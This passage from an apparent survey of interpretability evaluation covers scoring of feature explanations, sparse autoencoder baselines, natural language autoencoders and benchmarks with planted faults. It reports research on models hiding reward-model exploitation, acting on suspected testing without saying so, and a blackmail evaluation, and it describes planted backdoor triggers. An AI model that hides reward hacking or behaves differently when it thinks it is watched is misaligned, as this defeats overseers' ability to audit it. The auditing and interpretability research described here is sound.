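*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treated an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and a set of passages, and picks those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

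Paulo and colleagues said that a high fuzzing score with a lower detection score can show that an explanation identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "the word stop" should do fairly well on fuzzing if the wrongly marked tokens are other words, because the scorer only has to notice whether "stop" is marked. It should do worse on detection if some of the inactive passages contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't". Detection has the opposite weakness to fuzzing, because the scorer can pick the right passages without knowing which token matters.

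The choice of examples affects the explanations as well as the scores. Paulo and colleagues gave the explaining model 40 passages per feature. When they chose the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the explanations were concise and specific but didn't cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly from the whole range of activations made some explanations too broad to mean much. The researchers estimated that explaining a million features would cost $200, so a poor choice of passages would now produce bad explanations in very large numbers.

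### Describing what a feature does to the output

All of these scores are input-based, meaning they test whether an explanation predicts when a neuron or feature activates. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences, but an explanation of its inputs would be the same in both cases.

A description of when a neuron activates can leave out the neuron's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that an automated description of this kind didn't mention "John", even though the neuron adds "John" to a Llama model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Google's Gemma 2 model. It made the model produce words about reputation, but it had no simple explanation in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6.

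They proposed intervention scoring for such cases. A researcher activates the feature while the model writes, and a second model judges how likely the explanation is, given the resulting text. For an explanation z, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | text with the feature activated) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

If activating the "reputation" feature makes its explanation four times as likely, S is log 4, or about 1.39. Paulo and colleagues compared interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make almost any model repeat one word, which would be very easy to explain. They measured strength by how much the intervention changed the model's predicted probabilities.

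Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) also wrote explanations based on the tokens that become more likely when a feature is amplified. These output-based explanations predicted a feature's effect on the output better than input-based ones did, and combining the two worked best overall. An explanation that passes an input-based test may therefore be correct but unsuitable for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

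### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) tested the scores roughly as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They deliberately damaged the explanations and checked whether the scores fell. One check randomly removed many of the labels marking which inputs matched a concept, and another added many wrong labels. Several widely used scores hardly changed.

For example, suppose a neuron activates on 100 texts out of a million, and its explanation fits exactly those 100.

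| Texts the explanation fits | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Only 50 of them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 99.995% |
| The correct 100 and 100 wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 99.99% |

Precision alone doesn't detect activating texts that an explanation misses, and recall alone doesn't detect inactive texts that it wrongly includes. Accuracy hardly changes with either error, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all texts. F1 falls with both, but only if the test set contains the errors. A detection test might use the 100 activating texts and 100 random others. Only about one such test in 100 would contain any of the 100 texts that the bad explanation wrongly includes, so that explanation would almost always score as well as the good one. The test would be much harder to pass if its inactive texts closely resembled the active ones.

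Explanations of features from transformers with random weights can also score well, so even a score that changes when labels are wrong should be compared with a null baseline.

### Natural language autoencoders

A written explanation of a feature covers every text on which the feature activates. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which instead describes everything a model represents at one point in one text. The method trains two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation (here, the list of numbers for one token at one layer) into a description a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only this description and is trained to rebuild the activation from it.

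Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being explained. The team first trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to accurate reconstructions. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

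score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

After the training on summaries it was about 0.3 to 0.4, and by the end it was 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward depends only on the rebuilt activation, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The two models could develop a private code, with meanings that no reader would guess. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Readable but false text can also produce a good reconstruction. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The wrong name could still lead the reconstructor to an activation about that subject. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

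Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning. They also used five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as a trait of the user that was clear from the conversation. Results improved with training, but sometimes only a little. On one test, the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing versions of the method than for showing that the method is needed.

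The explanations made a substantial number of false claims about the text, and training did not reduce the rate. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. These results cover only claims that a reader can check against the text. The reason for using the method is to get claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody knows whether those are wrong more or less often.

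Editing the explanations gives some causal evidence. Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before it wrote the second line of a couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited the rest to match. They then rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. Replacing the real activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6. In another experiment, the model had been told that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave them when a user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often than a random change did. This result is better controlled because it was compared with a random change, but the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through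 Anthropic's public interface.

### From explanations to audits

The most persuasive case involves an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language, often well before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Like the Grad-CAM maps that had exposed a skewed set of photographs of doctors and nurses, the explanations pointed to a problem in the data that people could check without trusting the method.

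Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They explained 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation may be no higher than the rate in real coding sessions. Some evaluations had much higher rates. A summary on the website Noqta gives 26% for a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for ordinary users' conversations with Claude.

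The rates also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from suspicion. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, partly because the 50 tokens it samples are a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

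Researchers tested the practical value of natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the underlying cause of this behavior. According to Noqta, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and adding a natural language autoencoder did not improve their results.

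The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. When it mentioned the study, it may have been drawing on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This possibility matters a great deal for the claim that the text describes the activation, though it hardly matters to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the model under investigation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from a model that had never seen the documents would help separate the two sources.

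### Neuron descriptions in 2026

In the Goodfire paper that accompanied Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues returned to the task that OpenAI had begun with, describing single neurons. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
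- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these into the network repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- A model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy when the passages are random text. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage per thousand, and the judge is wrong on 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones and nearly 5,000 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. The third test shows that a description includes something that activates the neuron, as feature visualization did for vision networks, but other things may activate it too.

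The 73% figure is the strongest evidence of the three because it measures the neuron's effect on the model, not only when the neuron activates. In this it resembles the 2023 ablation check. The figure applies to strong activations, so the descriptions could still omit weaker responses, though Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations had most of the influence on later parts of the network.

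Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons could be practical units for tracing circuits. They studied how a Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, comparable to circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the outputs of neuron blocks, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. This result supports studying neurons, but it doesn't show that anyone can describe them accurately in a sentence.

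The main objection to Goodfire's results, raised by testingthewaters, is that they may depend on the collection of text, as the apparent meanings of BERT's neurons did. They may also depend on the choice of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Goodfire's, researchers normally study an expert's neurons only on the tokens sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai instead grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent clarity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not repeated the check on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

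testingthewaters also suggested a simple baseline for any explanation of this kind, which is whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The 95% figure can't answer that, because the judge was predicting when a neuron would activate and not what the model would do.

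## 2023 to 2026: sparse autoencoders against random and simple baselines

A written explanation can score highly even if the model doesn't use the feature it describes, because the score only measures how well the description fits the feature. From 2023, most of the features that researchers described came from sparse autoencoders, so researchers also needed to know whether the autoencoders found features that the model itself used.

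### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple design. An encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction d per feature:

f = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction has length 1. Training adjusts the directions and the numbers in W, b and c to lower

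loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets how much it counts.

Both terms in the loss are only proxies for finding the model's own features, because neither depends on what the model does with its activations. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of physics along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when "the" appears in a physics text. An autoencoder with these two features incurs a sparsity penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty proportional to √2, about 1.41. If the autoencoder has room for the combined feature, using it gives a lower loss.

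Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts in one of their larger autoencoders. They thought the sparsity penalty might have partly caused this, but also that the model itself might use these combinations of word and context because they allow sharper predictions. A low loss is compatible with either explanation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the proxies on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

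In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Unlike real features, the artificial features were active independently of each other, but this should have made the task easier.

### The evidence offered in 2023

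Bricken and colleagues could not find a satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, so they combined several kinds of evidence, as Olah's team had done for the curve detectors. They studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

Bricken and colleagues' case studies covered features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols). Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.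 They acknowledged choosing these features because they were easy to analyse.

To assess typical features, one team member rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anthropic's model Claude also predicted activations from written explanations better for features than for neurons. When it used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron made more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

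The paper that did most to popularize sparse autoencoders compared their features with neurons. An appendix adds a null baseline, the same model with the numbers in each weight matrix shuffled. On the automatic score for predicting activations, features from the shuffled model had a higher median than those from the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which is easy to describe and to predict. Human ratings still favoured the trained model, and judgements about which tokens a feature made more likely were no better than chance for the shuffled one. The automatic score therefore failed this test with random weights, while the other two measures passed.

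### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger version of this test. (They describe the 2023 scores as having separated trained from random one-layer models, which doesn't match the appendix.) They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

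- the trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either with or without its original token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input);
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

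For each autoencoder, they scored the explanations of 100 features with fuzzing, one of the tests that Paulo and colleagues introduced. The control scored near chance. The random transformers scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern.

A short calculation suggests one reason. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

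Wx = (WD)z

This is the same sparse combination with new directions, so an autoencoder can still find it. Text is sparse in this sense because any given word is absent from most positions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make their inputs look sparser, but they didn't determine which effect matters more.

One of their measures, how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, for example, a feature from a randomized version responded to the word "tasks", while one from the trained version responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

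### How far the comparison with saliency maps goes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups this result with the weight randomization tests on saliency maps. The reasoning is partly the same, since both use a random network as a null baseline.

However, Adebayo and colleagues directly compared saliency maps for the same photograph, while Heap and colleagues compared average scores for two different sets of features. The features did change when the weights were random, as the spread over tokens shows, but the scores did not reflect this. The result is closer to Tomsett and colleagues' 2019 finding that an edge detector did well on numerical tests of saliency maps. Both results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the methods being scored.

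A random network also has more for an autoencoder to describe than for a saliency map to explain. A saliency map is supposed to show why a network chose a label, and a classifier with random weights has no learned reason for its choice. A feature for "tasks" implies only that the activations are different when the word is "tasks". That is also true of a random transformer, so the autoencoder may be describing it correctly, as Heap and colleagues accept. Their result is a serious objection to citing a high score as evidence that the model learned to compute a feature, but not to claiming that the feature is present in the activations.

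### Autoencoders with random parts

For their null baseline, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training set only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the decoder's directions started random and could move only a limited distance.

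For the comparison they drew on SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues first released in December 2024. The comparison covered four properties:

- **Reconstruction:** how much of the variation in the activations the autoencoder explains. SAEBench also puts the rebuilt activations into the language model and measures how far its predictions change.
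- **Interpretability:** how accurate detection scoring is when half the texts activate the feature, so that guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing:** how well a probe can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the one feature that differs most between examples with and without it. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **Causal editing:** whether copying selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the first fact and preserving the others.

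The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

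On interpretability, the version with a decoder kept near random directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for full training.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on every test. Full training also had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. These comparisons covered two models and a total of three layers.

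The causal editing scores should be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. Such an edit never makes the model place Paris in Japan, but it preserves every other fact, so it should score about 0.5. The 0.554 for a fixed random decoder is therefore a poor result. At a later layer of the same model, even the trained autoencoder scored only 0.512, so the scores there could hardly have been used to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one.

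The strongest baseline in the table is also less random than it sounds, because training could move its directions until their cosine similarity with their starting points fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training had a lot of room to turn the features towards something meaningful. But this freedom can't fully explain the baseline's scores. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

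The large number of features probably explains much of the result for sparse probing. Among 73,728 features, some will track almost any concept by chance, just as a powerful probe can fit random labels. The activations also came from a trained model, so they contained learned information even when the encoder weights were random. These baselines therefore test what training the autoencoder adds. Comparisons with random transformers test what training the language model adds, so an autoencoder could pass either test and fail the other.

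### Simple methods on the same task

Researchers can also test whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, without settling whether their features are the true ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used probing as the task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. If an autoencoder has separated a model's concepts, a probe trained on a few of its features should need less data than one trained on all the raw activations, and should be less affected by misleading data.

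Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once from the baselines alone and once with the autoencoder probes included, and compared the two choices on separate test data. Choosing the method on the test data would have credited the autoencoders with lucky results.

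With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as candidates slightly lowered average test performance. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the probes to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in either condition, although they were selected on up to 40 tasks.

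The researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression in two other conditions, because the validation data would have been misleading there. The autoencoder probe did no better on average when they flipped up to half of the training labels. It often did worse across eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

The features' descriptions did help explain some of these failures. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and its eight features included one for objects used in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the features that a language model ranked as most relevant, the probe's AUC on the altered texts rose slightly, by 0.024. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

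In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks and announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Members of the team had built Gemma Scope, the public collection of autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma, so they had good reason to want the method to work. The two reports are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

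### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Probing tasks favour the simple methods in one respect. Each task tests for a concept that someone has already labelled, and a probe can use those labels to search for the best direction. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so its defenders can argue that it is better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

Bricken and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, and a larger one had three. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. It turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't expected a one-layer model to make. They could check this without trusting the autoencoder by decoding the strings, and only the third feature's strongest examples contained readable text.

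Discovering something true and unexpected with an autoencoder shows that the method can do this, but not that it does so more often than a simpler method would. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing that. Their autoencoders seemed useful for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data that nobody had labelled in advance, but they then got similar results with simple methods. A proper comparison would give two groups of researchers the same model and the same amount of time, one with an autoencoder and one with something like clustering, and count the discoveries that held up.

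### Steering and the strength of an intervention

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that its answer takes on a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark that Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts helped write, found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

Sparse autoencoders may have done poorly at steering partly because users picked the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, which they called a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features. The autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, so they did contain directions that were good for steering. But supervision requires someone to know the concept in advance, so this approach gives up the advantage cited in defence of sparse autoencoders,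 that they can discover unknown concepts.

Any ranking of steering methods also depends on how much each one changes the model's activations. Suppose two steering vectors of equal length make a model mention cities in 60% and 40% of its answers, but the first disturbs the model's other predictions twice as much. If a researcher lengthens the second vector until it causes as much disturbance as the first, the model might mention cities in 70% of its answers, which would rank the second vector higher.

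In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (October 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied only how strongly each feature counted as active, keeping the language model, the decoder's directions and a small group of features fixed. They copied the group's activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects and recorded whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They used the activations from the autoencoder's own encoder as the reference.

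On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the reference produced 175 switches. When Zhang and colleagues used an alternative set of feature activations and scaled the change to the same total length, they lost 11 of those switches and gained one on another input. When they instead scaled the change to have the same effect on the model's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, every outcome matched the reference.

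The difference was larger for alternatives that they had built to differ from the reference while keeping the same length at every token. In Gemma 2 9B these disagreed with the reference on 77 of 478 inputs. After Zhang and colleagues matched the effect on probabilities, only 8 disagreements remained. (They had tried 504 inputs, but couldn't match the other 26.)

Some of this agreement arises because the matching uses the model's output on the input being tested, including the probabilities of "is" and "are". Leaving those two words out of the calculation resulted in two fewer switches in the Llama comparison. Matching probabilities also wasn't always the best method. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token brought the average effect within 0.012 logits of the reference, compared with 0.047 for matching probabilities.

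Zhang and colleagues compared different activations for one autoencoder's features. They didn't compare autoencoders with simpler methods, so their results don't overturn *AxBench*. But the results mean that "equal strength" has several reasonable definitions, and a benchmark could favour different methods depending on which definition it uses.

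## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks built around known answers

Most tests of explanations use a network that nobody fully understands. From 2023, several groups instead built a mechanism into a network, or hid a fault in one, and checked whether interpretability methods could find it.

### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. For one fault, they pasted a smiley face into a small share of the training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". The trained network classified 95.8% of test images with the smiley as bullfrogs. Other faults were triggered by a change to the style of the whole picture or by ordinary objects, such as forks.

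The team used the pasted patches to test 16 saliency methods on two networks, with 100 photographs. The correct map was 1 for every pixel in the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a method's score was the correlation between its map and the correct one. The baseline was an edge detector, as in the 2018 randomization tests. Only occlusion, the 2013 method of covering parts of an image, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients, did slightly better than it on average.

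The researchers still had to choose how to score the maps when they knew the correct answer. They had earlier used the average distance between each map and the correct one. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always lost to a blank map. The patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 8.2%, so a blank map has an average distance of 0.082. A map that marks the whole patch perfectly but gives every other pixel 0.1 has a worse distance of 0.092.

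The correct map is partly an assumption. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth alone, a faithful map would highlight only the mouth and score lower. A compact patch also suits occlusion. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion can struggle with very small or large features and with sets of features.

In these tests, the user already had a picture containing the trigger. The team also tested nine tools that generate or assemble images to reveal a fault without such a picture. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool got people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

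### Networks with known circuits

With a planted trigger, researchers know which part of the input matters, but not how the network processes it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A neuron block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks so far. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Researchers know what every part does because the compiler put it there. Conmy and colleagues used two networks compiled this way to test their circuit search.

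Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with mostly zero weights and a separate place for each variable in the running list of numbers. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of that list. The network above then needed 6 numbers per token instead of 14 to do its task about as well. But when they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its layer outputs drifted from the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, even though it stayed almost perfectly accurate. It seemed to store each token's target position as one number, while the program used a separate slot for every position. Compression had made the network more natural, but the program no longer described it exactly.

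Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *InterpBench* to follow chosen circuits instead of compiling them. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training adapts interchange interventions. It swaps an activation in the network and the matching variable in the program, and penalizes the network if the two outputs differ.

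That penalty alone still lets components outside the circuit affect the output. Suppose one component computes 3x + 2, as assigned, but two components outside the circuit add x and −x to the output. The extra terms cancel, so the network passes every test of the assigned component. But if a researcher copies the first extra component's activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the output changes from 5 to 9. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations outside the circuit during training and penalized any change from the correct output.

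The researchers examined 16 of the networks closely. When they replaced activations with averages, only components in the intended circuit affected the output. When they replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuit also affected it. They acknowledged that the intended circuits might not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider replacing activations with zeros unreliable. The networks' weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

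The benchmark revealed differences between methods that earlier comparisons had not. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), and plain edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly. However, the networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they matched the circuit perfectly. The benchmark's construction may therefore have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

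### Functions with known descriptions

To test written explanations, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, such as "give a country's capital, except in South America". A language model acting as an agent chooses inputs, receives the outputs, and writes a description, code that imitates the function, or both.

The strongest agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that figure matters less than how much the result depended on the scoring rule. The agent's code reproduced the right outputs for 23% of the functions that manipulate text, but its descriptions of them scored 82%. That score measured how often another model could use a description to pick the matching input–output pair from three, so guessing would score 33%. Suppose a function reverses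 a word and also changes "a" to "b", turning "apple" into "elppb". The description "reverses the word" is incomplete, but it would usually be enough to pick out the right pair.

The agent's score at identifying the concept a function responds to rose from 56% to 89% when it started with ten example words, two of them relevant. Without them, it had often failed because it never tried the right words. Schwettmann and colleagues gave agents access only to inputs and outputs, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can describe what a component does but not how it does it.

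### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 8 billion weights. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on examples the researchers have not seen.

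One track tests methods for finding circuits. Let m be the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced by its activation on the altered prompt. If m is 3 for the full network, −1 for ∅ and 2 for the circuit, f is 3/4. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, so that it can't win by choosing a convenient size. With k as the share of connections kept, the two scores are

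circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The performance ratio is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the distance is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. For example, a circuit that leaves out GPT-2's negative name movers could have an f of 1.5. If it did so at every size, its performance ratio would be 1.5, a high score, but its distance would be 0.5, where the best possible value is 0. Mueller and colleagues separated the scores because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both aims.

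They also used the *InterpBench* approach to train a model with a known indirect-object circuit. Because the circuit was known, they could measure how well each method's ranking of connections separated those in the circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen (lower is better) |
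|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The distances in the table are for indirect objects. Integrated gradients over inputs, which uses an idea that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for heatmaps in 2017, did best overall on this circuit benchmark. Circuits found with activations from altered prompts did better than those found with average activations, but the evaluation used the same altered prompts, which favours the former.

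The other track tests whether a method can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm. When a model adds 17 and 25, it might store whether to carry a one. If a method has found that variable, copying in its value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

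The table shows averages over layers in Gemma 2 2B for three variables: the letter of a multiple-choice answer, that answer's position in the list, and a city's continent. "Plain numbers" are the individual entries of an activation, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons.

| What the method swaps | Letter | Position | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
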